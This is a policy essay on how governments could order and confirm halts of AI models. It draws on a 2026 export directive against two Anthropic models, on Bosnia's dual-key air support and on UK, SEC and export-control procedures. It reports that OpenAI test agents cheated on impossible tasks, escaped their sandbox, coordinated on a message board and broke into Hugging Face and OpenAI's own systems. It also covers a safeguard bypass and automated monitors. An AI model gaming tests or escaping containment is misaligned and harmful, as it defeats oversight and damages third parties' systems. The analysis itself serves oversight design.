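The warning that led to the directive came from another company. Anthropic said Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Roll Call reported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a US company took the concern to senior government officials. The concern was that the method let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

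Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company announced that day that it was removing both models for all users because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had removed them by the following afternoon. Anthropic therefore took at most a day to comply after receiving the directive.

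Anthropic disputed the case for the directive, saying that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The weaknesses exposed in a demonstration were already known, and other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities did give a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

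On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed off. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments that Lutnick cited. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

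There is little evidence that officials consulted one another. The company that raised the concern approached several of them, so Lutnick may not have been the only one to discuss it, but neither Anthropic nor Mayer Brown describes another department agreeing or objecting. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so it had people who could have judged how serious the bypass was. Neither firm says whether Lutnick asked them.

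The directive shows that an order with one signature can take two leading models off the market within a day. Neither account gives a date for the Amazon report or the approach to the government, so it's unclear how long officials worked on the order before issuing it. If lawyers spent two days drafting the letter, a second official could have studied the evidence in that time without adding any delay.

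A second official whose agreement was required could have asked whether other models could do the same thing, which a technical team might have checked in hours. The official could also have questioned the directive's legal basis. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and by the end of June a customer with employees in Canada had sued over the directive.

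An invented example illustrates what such questions would have been worth. Suppose that leaving a possibly dangerous model running for an hour does ten times as much harm as switching it off for an hour, and that any halt, even a delayed one, would still have ended at the 18-day mark. Waiting 16 hours for a second signature would then have been worthwhile only if the wait had at least a 35 per cent chance of preventing the halt. A two-hour wait would have needed only a 4 per cent chance.

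Nobody can tell from this case whether a second official would have objected, or whether the halt prevented any harm. Anthropic said it had received no report of a worrying bypass that led to a harmful result, but it was defending its own product. The quick shutdown also depended on the company controlling its models and choosing to obey. Officials can sometimes limit a model without any order. That same month, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

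### The break-in at Hugging Face

The danger in July developed faster, and this time no official ordered a halt. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on agents it had tried to seal off from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

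The table combines METR's findings with the technical report from OpenAI and a forensic timeline from Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and shut it down |
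| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives the agents confidential internal data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last attacker action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
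| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI, about activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | The two companies compare notes, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

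Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then the attack had slowed, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were involved. By its own account, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a worried customer. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to 16 July, based on an OpenAI conference talk.

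The government heard about the attack before it could have known whose AI to halt. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after someone had notified the FBI. Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), which doesn't say when the briefing took place.

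A halt order has to name a developer, and nobody could identify the developer of these agents until 20 July, about nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's data. If three keyholders had then taken three hours to agree, they would have added less than 2 per cent to that delay. Even if officials had known the developer when the intrusion began, and had decided as quickly as they did in the March 2023 bank rescues, which took about two days, they would have ordered the halt only shortly before Hugging Face ended the attack on its own.

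The best chance to prevent the break-in came two weeks before it, on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test without asking anyone outside the company but chose to let it run. A week later the company knew that agents had taken over the software store, and still resumed testing within two days. The managers responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the message board meant. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A faster decision procedure would not have fixed the failure, because the problem was that the company didn't understand what was happening.

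Hours did matter on 19 July, when the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a machine between the midday alert and the first attempts to stop the test. Three more hours at that point could have let them go much further. Compliance was also slow, even though OpenAI was willing to stop. The company did not end all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

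Briefing the keyholders could easily have taken longer than getting them to agree. Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours. The independent inquiry took three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of AI. Keyholders who insisted on independent evidence of that quality would have waited for days, so in an emergency they would have to accept rougher evidence.

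### Reporting deadlines and hours of deliberation

Both House bills give companies far longer to report an incident than three officials should normally need to discuss one. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe a critical safety incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days after the company learns of the incident.

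The table applies the two longer periods to the events at OpenAI. The agents first obtained Hugging Face's data on 11 July.

| If the clock had started on | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, the first alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, when responders found the takeover of the software store | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | 23 July | 4 August |

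If a 72-hour deadline had run from 5 July, the report would have been due three days before the break-in. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived on the day OpenAI discovered the connection itself. But lawyers could argue about when either deadline should start to run. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model, with no exception for tests, and the takeover of the software store arguably qualified. OpenAI could have replied that its managers did not yet understand what they were seeing. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have required a report at all, because it exempts structured testing.

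These are maximum periods, and an alarmed company might call the government immediately. Still, lawmakers who worry about the delay from a second signature have more reason to worry about these deadlines. In the earlier waiting-time example, requiring replies from all three officials instead of one added an average of 50 minutes. Shortening the FRONTIER Act's deadline from 72 hours to 24 could save up to two days.

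The same bill allows for delay at another step. An outside assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. Congress could require a phone call within an hour and let the written referral follow.

### The dual key in Bosnia

Shared authority delayed an emergency decision in Bosnia, with terrible consequences. From 1993, NATO aircraft were available to protect UN peacekeepers and the "safe areas", towns that the UN Security Council had declared off limits to attack. Under the "dual key" arrangement, the UN and NATO both had to approve the use of air power. The UN Secretary-General delegated much of the UN's authority to his representative in the region, Yasushi Akashi.

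Secretary-General Kofi Annan's report to the General Assembly, *The Fall of Srebrenica* (1999), describes how the UN handled requests for air support in Srebrenica, a safe area with a small Dutch garrison. Bosnian Serb forces attacked on 6 July 1995. The Dutch commander asked for air support several times, and his UN superiors discouraged or turned down the early requests. On the evening of 10 July, General Bernard Janvier, the UN's military commander for the region, discussed a request with his staff and put off the decision.

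The next morning the Dutch troops expected air strikes, while headquarters thought it had not yet received a proper request. NATO aircraft had been in the air since early morning and had to return to Italy to refuel. Janvier and Akashi gave their approval around midday, and the first bombs were dropped at about 2:40 p.m. Srebrenica fell that afternoon. Over the following days Serb forces murdered thousands of its men and boys.

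Part of this delay was procedural. Requests had to pass through several headquarters, and people at different levels misunderstood what the others were waiting for. But the UN was also reluctant to use its key. According to Annan's report, officials feared being drawn into the war, losing control of the bombing once it began, and exposing peacekeepers to reprisals. The last fear was reasonable, since Serb forces had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after air strikes that May. But Annan concluded, with hindsight, that the UN had been wrong to resist air power so firmly.

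The UN's reluctance would have caused much the same delay even if the UN had held the only key. If NATO had held it, the aircraft would probably have attacked sooner, though nobody can say whether that would have saved the town.

After Srebrenica the UN moved its key from civilian officials to its generals. On 28 August a shell killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo. General Rupert Smith approved air strikes for the UN within a day, and NATO began a large bombing campaign early on 30 August, once exposed peacekeepers had left the town of Goražde. Air strikes still required both keys, but a commander who was close to events and prepared to act now held the UN's.

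Keys to an AI halt should therefore go to officials who can answer directly, without waiting for evidence to pass through other offices. Congress should also consider what each keyholder stands to lose. The UN hesitated partly because its own people were at risk, and a department that relied on a model for its daily work might hesitate to switch it off. The UN also feared starting something it could not undo, but that concern should weigh less for an AI halt, which can be reversed, unlike a bombing.

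### How fast a crisis could move

Views on how fast AI will advance range from days to decades. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI becomes superintelligent less than a year after it starts outperforming the best programmers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

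These forecasts are about the growth of AI's abilities and its effects on society, and a particular emergency could be sudden even if that growth is slow. The July attack is better evidence of how fast an emergency can move. Axios reports that sources told Bloomberg the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. OpenAI expects deliberate attackers to use similar groups of agents and to be more sophisticated. Hugging Face emphasizes that a capable person could have exploited the same weaknesses, though the agents could try thousands of paths and keep going when most failed. Such incidents may not be rare. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during tests.

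The following figures are guesses, and they assume that a clear report has already reached the government. With one decider, briefing takes an hour, the decision takes another, and serving the order and complying with it take two more, for a total of four hours. With three keyholders, briefing and agreement take two hours each, so the total is six. If one keyholder is asleep and takes seven hours to agree, the total is 11. But the OpenAI shutdown shows that compliance alone can take days.

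| Time from the report until the harm is done | Comparable event | One decider (4 hours) | Three keyholders (6 hours) | Three keyholders, one asleep (11 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | Copying a terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit connection | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 5½ hours | The gap between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test at OpenAI on 19 July | In time | Too late | Too late |
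| 13 hours | The agents' advance from one Hugging Face server process to control of several clusters | In time | In time | In time |
| 2½ days | The whole intrusion at Hugging Face | In time | In time | In time |

On these assumptions, neither one official nor three could order a halt in time to prevent damage done within four hours of the report. Requiring agreement would make the halt too late for harms that take between four and six hours, or between four and 11 if a keyholder is slow to answer. Either procedure would be fast enough for slower harms. If the report itself comes days late, as it would have in July, both would be too slow even for a harm that takes two and a half days.

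Only protection that is already in place helps against the fastest dangers. A company can build a test environment that stays secure even when one safeguard fails, or let an automatic monitor block an agent's actions without waiting for a person. OpenAI offers customers an automatic reviewer but had not used it in the test. It found afterwards that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Such a monitor will sometimes stop harmless work, but interrupting a test run is far less disruptive than taking a product away from millions of customers.

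A halt that comes too late to prevent the first harm can still limit later harm. For example, thieves may have copied a model's weights in minutes, but the original might still be attacking other systems the next day.

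## Rules that let a halt start quickly and require agreement to continue it

In those estimates, one official could halt a model two hours sooner than three keyholders, or seven hours sooner if one of the three was asleep. Congress could keep that time advantage and still require agreement by letting one official start a halt with a provisional order, which would lapse unless other keyholders confirmed it. It could also require more agreement for broader halts, specify whether a keyholder's silence counts as agreement, and provide for named deputies and for triggers that the keyholders agree on in advance. Surveillance, securities and export law already contain versions of all these devices.

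### One official starts, another confirms

British law normally requires a "double lock" for warrants to intercept communications. A minister decides to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant without that approval. Section 24 of the Investigatory Powers Act, in *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications*, gives a Judicial Commissioner until the end of the third working day after the warrant was issued to approve or refuse it. A refusal ends the warrant, and nobody may renew it.

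A halt statute should set its deadline in hours rather than working days. A minister who signs on a Friday evening has until the end of Wednesday, and a company with a halted model would lose the weekend too.

The main weakness of later confirmation is that a refusal can't undo what has already happened. Under section 25 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016), anything officials did under the warrant before it ended remains lawful. The judge can order them to destroy the material they collected, but a judge who refused to continue an AI halt couldn't bring back the customers a company lost while its model was off.

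Short deadlines also tend to get longer. During the Covid pandemic, British regulations extended the three-working-day deadline to nine. After the attacks of September 2001, a U.S. House of Representatives committee report (2001) proposed raising the time limit on certain emergency orders by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 10 business days to 30, and in some circumstances to 90 calendar days. Congress eventually allowed 30 calendar days.

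### More agreement for broader halts

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act requires more agreement for a larger halt. According to the U.S. Code's *Registration requirements for securities*, the SEC may on its own suspend trading in one security for up to 10 business days. It may also suspend all trading for up to 90 calendar days, but that order takes effect only once the President tells the SEC that he does not disapprove. Before a market-wide halt, the SEC must also consult the Treasury Secretary, the Federal Reserve Board and the futures regulator, "unless such consultation is impracticable in light of the emergency". The AI Kill Switch Act has no such exception.

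The SEC once suspended trading in a company's shares for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. The Court called even the ten-day power "awesome", as quoted in the Justice Department's *Delegation of Authority to Approve Suspension of Securities Trading* (1982).

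That opinion dealt with a different problem. The statute then required the President to approve a market-wide halt; Congress later required only that the President not disapprove. The White House asked whether the President could delegate the decision to the Treasury Secretary, and the Justice Department concluded that he could, because nothing in the statute or its history ruled it out. The same reasoning could defeat a concurrence requirement for AI. If a statute required the President's agreement to a halt ordered by the Commerce Secretary and did not mention delegation, the President might delegate that decision to the same Secretary.

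The breadth of a halt is also harder to measure for AI than for securities. One company's shares are a small part of the market, but thousands of businesses may depend on one model. If a statute based the required agreement on the number of models halted, it would require too little to halt the most popular one. The number of users and the type of use would both be better measures. The type of use matters because cutting off hospitals does more harm than cutting off an equal number of hobbyists.

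The SEC also has an emergency power between these two. It can restrict trading across much of the market for 10 business days, and extend the restriction to 30 calendar days, without waiting for the President. In September 2008 it used this power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in about 800 financial stocks. Section 12(k) lets the President end such an order or a market-wide halt, but not the suspension of a single stock. If Congress copied this structure for AI, officials who could not get agreement to a full halt might still be able to impose severe restrictions.

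### A list that is easier to join than to leave

The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies to which American firms may not export certain goods without a licence. The End-User Review Committee decides who is on it. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and from the Treasury where appropriate. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a regulation of the BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, lets the committee add a name by majority vote but requires a unanimous vote to remove one or change an entry. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, checked in August 2026, has the same wording.

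Suppose three of the four departments think a company is harmless and the fourth thinks it is dangerous. With this split, an unlisted company stays off the list and a listed one stays on it, so the outcome depends only on whether the company was already listed.

In a hypothetical case where each of four departments would independently vote to release a wrongly listed company with probability 0.8, all four would do so 41 per cent of the time, and at least three would do so 82 per cent of the time. Requiring all four votes instead of three would therefore halve the company's chance of getting off the list.

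But the objecting department does not have an absolute veto, because any dissatisfied member can take the case to a higher committee, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) has the committee and the board decide by majority vote. The case could take up to 67 days to reach the President if every body used all its allotted time. The company cannot escalate the case itself, and it has no right to the department's ordinary appeal procedure.

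The bureau uses the opposite voting rules for a list of trusted foreign buyers. Under the BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to grant a buyer trusted status, but a majority can take it away. Both sets of rules make restrictions easier to impose than to lift. That may be reasonable for exports, where a sensitive machine is hard to recover once it has left the country and a refused buyer can often find another seller.

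For AI halts, a serious drawback of this arrangement is that one keyholder could keep a model off after the others had concluded that the alarm was false. That keyholder would have a motive to do so, because the public would blame whoever released a dangerous model but might never notice the benefits lost by keeping a harmless one off. A lapse rule instead requires the supporters of a halt to keep winning agreement.

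The same regulation lets the committee decide to notify a party individually by an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department probably used against Anthropic in June 2026. Several departments therefore already had a procedure for agreeing on such letters, although the committee does not appear in published accounts of the June directive.

### What silence should mean

Export licensing also has a deemed-approval rule. The Commerce Department sends a licence application to other departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* requires a department that recommends denial to give reasons and cite the legal basis for them. If by the deadline a department has made no recommendation, or has recommended denial without the required reasons and legal basis, it "shall be deemed to have no objection" to whatever Commerce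 decides.

Requiring reasons would work for halts too, because it would stop a keyholder from blocking an order without explaining why. The main weakness of deemed approval is that an official can approve an order without deciding whether to. An official who doubts the evidence but fears blame can let the deadline pass and later claim never to have agreed. An impatient colleague could also send the request when the official is least likely to see it.

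Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an EU country's restriction on an AI system is already in force during the three months allowed for objections, and it stands if nobody objects. If somebody does object and the measure is found justified, the European Commission's *Article 81* requires all member states to restrict the system. Otherwise, the country that acted must withdraw its measure. An objection therefore leads to a decision on whether the restriction is justified, whereas a simple veto would end it.

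How a rule should treat an official's silence probably depends on how much time has passed. In the first hours, silence usually means that the official is asleep or travelling, so there is a case for letting a halt continue. After three days, with deputies available, it more likely means reluctance, and treating it as agreement would defeat the purpose of asking. The 24-hour court default for seizing a financial firm does not make this distinction.

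### Deputies for absent keyholders

Britain learned from experience that officials whose agreement is required need deputies. Intercepting a member of Parliament's communications requires a "triple lock", in which the minister, the judge and the Prime Minister must all agree. Paul Scott recounts in *Spying on Parliamentarians* (2024) that nobody could use the procedure when Boris Johnson went into hospital with Covid in 2020, because the law did not let anyone take his place.

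Section 22 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* fixed this by letting the Prime Minister designate up to five Secretaries of State as deputies. A deputy may act only if the decision is urgent and the Prime Minister is either incapacitated or has no secure means of communication. The deputy must know enough about such operations to decide, and cannot be the minister seeking the warrant, so nobody can supply two of the three agreements.

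The Act has two gaps that a halt statute should avoid. It allows the Prime Minister to designate deputies but does not require it, and it does not provide for a deputy to act when the Prime Minister has a conflict of interest. Lord Anderson, who reviewed the law for the government, had recommended that it cover such conflicts, and he complained that the gap gives a Prime Minister an effective veto over the interception of his own communications. A keyholder who owns shares in a halted company, or who is negotiating a contract with it, would be in a similar position.

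Deputies can also weaken a safeguard. If the keyholder chooses them, they may be more compliant than the keyholder, and staff who want a signature may declare the keyholder unavailable too quickly. The absent-member fallback for Federal Reserve lending guards against the second problem by requiring a written finding that officials tried every available means of contact.

### Triggers agreed in advance

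US stock exchanges halt trading without waiting for anyone's agreement when prices collapse. Under SEC-approved rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. These "circuit breakers" halted trading on four days in March 2020. Officials had debated and set the percentages beforehand, so nobody had to debate a halt during the panic.

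Keyholders could agree on similar triggers for AI, such as a model taking control of computers outside its test environment. OpenAI's responders found something close to that on 5 July 2026, six days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a trigger would have prompted officials to consider a halt before the break-in, if the company had reported what it found.

No single public number measures AI danger the way a share index measures share prices. A trigger precise enough to apply at night will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, but if the wording is vague, officials will still argue about whether to halt. Companies may also interpret events so that they fall just short of the trigger. It is therefore safer to use a trigger to wake the keyholders than to make it the only ground for a halt.

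The FRONTIER Act partly provides for agreed triggers. A final order must apply any assessment methods that the Commerce Secretary has published, but the Secretary does not have to publish any. The bill's rules for ending a halt are firmer than its rules for starting one. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them.

### Where the FRONTIER Act could take a second agreement

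The FRONTIER Act already divides a halt into stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and can last up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses within seven days of that decision, so the Secretary must either replace it with a final order or allow the model to run again.

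A final order lasts 90 days and requires a full written finding. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. To keep a model off for more than a year, a Secretary would need one provisional order, one final order and three renewals, which together could last 405 days. None of these steps would require anyone else's agreement.

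| Stage | Time limit in the bill | Who decides under the bill | Where other keyholders could come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | 45 days | Commerce Secretary | Confirmation within 72 hours of service |
| Company's hearing | Decision within 30 days of the request | Commerce Secretary | A hearing officer whom another keyholder chooses |
| Final order | 90 days | Commerce Secretary | Agreement before it takes effect |
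| Renewal | 90 days each, with no limit on the number | Commerce Secretary | Agreement to each renewal |
| Company's request to lift the order | Answer within 14 days | Commerce Secretary | Agreement before the Secretary can refuse |

The drafting would be simple. Congress could add the passing of 72 hours without confirmation to the bill's list of three events that end a provisional order, and add the other keyholders' written agreement to the conditions for a final order. It would also have to change Section 8(b)(4), which gives the Secretary final authority.

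Congress should keep the bill's ban on successive orders. The Secretary may not issue another provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. Without that ban, a Secretary whose order was not confirmed could sign a new one every 72 hours, much as the SEC kept renewing its ten-day suspensions.

### A model rule

The rule below combines these devices. Its keyholders are the Commerce Secretary, the Homeland Security Secretary and a new technical board of five members. The President could dismiss the board's members but could not replace them with acting officials.

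1. **Start.** The Commerce Secretary may halt one developer's models for up to 72 hours. If the Secretary does not act, the Homeland Security Secretary and the board may do so together. A halt covering several developers needs both secretaries from the start.
2. **Confirmation.** The order lapses after 72 hours unless the board, by at least three votes, and one of the two secretaries confirm it. They must let the developer respond first. Confirmation lasts 30 days.
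3. **Renewal.** Each further 30 days requires a new written finding by the board and both secretaries.
4. **Silence.** If a keyholder's failure to answer prevents confirmation, the order continues once for 24 hours. After that, silence counts as refusal.
5. **Deputies.** Each secretary must name two Senate-confirmed deputies in advance. Nobody may act for two keyholders, or decide on a company with which they are negotiating or have a financial interest. If the board has fewer than three members, a federal judge decides whether the evidence meets the legal test.
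6. **Triggers.** The keyholders publish a list of triggers every year. When one occurs, the Commerce Secretary must order a halt within two hours or record the reasons for not doing so.
7. **No repeats.** After an order lapses, nobody may issue another on the same facts.

Seventy-two hours is a judgement, but the bank rescues of March 2023 suggest it is workable, since three agencies gathered evidence and agreed in about two days. The confirmation stage gives the board a veto because the President controls both secretaries. It does not also require both secretaries to agree, because early evidence is likely to be poor and a unanimity rule would then release too many dangerous models from the halt.

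### Three cases

**Loss of control at night.** At 1:30 on a Saturday morning, a company reports that its agents have seized servers outside their test environment and are copying files. This is on the list of triggers. The Commerce Secretary is asleep, so a deputy takes the briefing and signs at 3:30. If service and compliance take two hours, the model is off by 5:30. If the rule required three signatures first and one official slept for another seven hours, it would not stop the model until 12:30 p.m.

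The keyholders then have until early on Tuesday to confirm the order. If the logs show by Sunday that the agents escaped, the board and a secretary have plenty of time to confirm it. If the logs show a routine backup, the Secretary can lift the order that day. The rule fails only if the agents cause damage before 5:30, and no procedure that requires an official's signature would have been much faster.

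A company's chief executive has criticised the President. The day before the company launches a new product, the Commerce Secretary halts the product on a pretext, citing a minor flaw in its safeguards that rival models share. The company complies and loses its launch. When the board asks for evidence of imminent catastrophe, the Secretary offers little, and four members vote against continuing the halt. The order lapses, and rule 7 prevents a second one on the same flaw.

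Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the same Secretary could have kept the product off for 45 days and then issued a final order. The model rule reduces the 45 days to three, or four if the board does not answer, but it does not prevent the abuse, because three days were enough if the aim was to spoil the launch. The President could also dismiss the board before it voted, though a judge would then have to examine the evidence. The Secretary could try a different law, so the rule would need a clause closing off other routes to the same halt.

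**Disagreement over ambiguous evidence.** An outside assessor suspects that a model is hiding an ability to help design pathogens. Two tests suggest that it is, and three find nothing. The Commerce Secretary halts the model. At the confirmation stage, the board votes three to two to continue the halt. The Homeland Security Secretary disagrees, but the board and one secretary are enough to extend it. The model stays off for another 30 days while the assessors run better tests.

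Suppose those tests are also inconclusive. Renewal needs both secretaries, and the Homeland Security Secretary still refuses, so the model returns to service. If it was hiding the ability, the rule will have returned a dangerous model to service. Under a rule like the Entity List's, one keyholder who was still worried could have kept it off indefinitely. Most likely, all three keyholders would compromise by blocking questions about biology and letting everything else resume. That would be sensible only if the model can't evade the block.

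A legislator's view of the third case depends on which mistake seems worse after a month of investigation. The rule is based on the assumption that the evidence improves during that month. In the earlier worked example, each official agreed to a halt in 90 per cent of real emergencies and 20 per cent of false alarms, and the officials unanimously approved only 73 per cent of justified halts. If a month of testing improved those individual figures to 99 per cent and 5 per cent, the officials would unanimously continue 97 per cent of justified halts and almost no wrongful ones. If they learned nothing from testing, raising the threshold would mainly release dangerous models.

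### What the rule changes in numbers

The same worked example, with 100 real emergencies in 1,000 reports, compares the rule with a single Secretary over the first 33 days. It treats the board as one more official of equal ability and assumes nobody learns anything during the first 72 hours.

| Outcome over 33 days | Commerce Secretary alone | Model rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies never halted | 10 | 1.9 |
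| Real emergencies halted, then released after three days | 0 | 9.0 |
| Wrongful halts | 180 | 208.8 |
| Wrongful halts lasting more than three days | 180 | 64.8 |
| Total days of wrongful halt | 5,940 | 2,570 |

The rule starts more wrongful halts, because the Homeland Security Secretary and the board can act when the Commerce Secretary will not. But it ends most of them after three days and reduces the total time that harmless models spend switched off by more than half. However, in nine real emergencies, the keyholders let a dangerous model resume. That figure is pessimistic, since officials should learn something from three days of access to a company's logs. The confirming keyholders might instead simply copy the Secretary, in which case they would release no models, dangerous or harmless.

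### Whether a brief halt can do lasting harm

A halt can do lasting harm even if it ends on time. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) argues that a ten-day trading suspension can become a "practical death sentence for a stock". Shares that trade outside the main exchanges are especially vulnerable, because brokers generally cannot resume quoting them after the suspension until one broker has reviewed up-to-date information about the company.

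An AI company does not face that obstacle, since it can switch its model back on within hours. It would lose money when customers moved to a rival during the halt or decided the product was too risky to rely on. Much of that harm could occur on the first day, so a shorter limit on the halt would not reduce it proportionally.

A shorter limit on how long a halt can last before others must agree would still greatly reduce the revenue that one official could put at risk. For a product that earns $500 million a year, the minimum for coverage under the AI Kill Switch Act, three days' revenue is about $4 million and 45 days' revenue is about $62 million. For a product that earns 100 times as much, the figures are about $410 million and $6.2 billion. Partial orders would reduce these amounts further, for example by letting hospitals and network defenders keep their access.

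Some people will also want to use brief emergency powers for other purposes. On 16 July 2026, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to suspend a Chinese company's shares for 10 business days whenever the government adds it to certain national-security lists. Any danger from such a company would last longer than ten days, so the suspension would mainly warn investors or penalize the company. If one official can order a halt alone, that is a reason to define an emergency narrowly and to require the official to explain the order in writing within hours.

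A brief halt can still do harm. But requiring full agreement at the start would expose the public to harm in every real emergency that develops faster than the keyholders can agree. A company wrongly halted for three days can at least be compensated, if Congress provides for it. A statute could require compensation for proven losses when the keyholders refuse to confirm a halt, though a Secretary might then hesitate to issue a justified order for fear of a large bill.

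### Whether confirmation becomes routine

The British figures look bad at first sight. Judicial Commissioners refused nine of the 6,095 applications for targeted interception and hacking warrants they considered in 2024, or about one in 680, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* from IPCO, the office that oversees these powers. Officials used the urgent procedure for 829 of the warrants, or roughly one in seven, so acting before getting approval was not rare.

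IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* attributes the small number of refusals to careful preparation by applicants and rigour by the judges. The regulator is defending its own work, but refusals do understate the judges' influence. Across all the powers they review, the judges asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases in 2024 and refused 13 applications. They approved most of the 93 after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request. Some weak applications probably never reach a judge. The figures are consistent with both careful applicants and deferential judges, and they do not list refusals of urgent warrants separately.

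Halts should be easier to scrutinize than secret warrants, because a halted company would contest every claim, whereas the target of a secret warrant cannot argue against it. Keyholders would also see perhaps a few cases a year, so they would be less likely to approve halts out of habit. But they would be under more pressure to approve, because refusing to confirm a halt means letting a system suspected of being dangerous run again, and an official who does that and turns out to be wrong will find it hard to explain.

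Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency can continue even if Congress skips the required reviews. The Act's text, as published by Legislationline, requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The houses ignored that duty for decades. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025 because presidents had renewed it every year.

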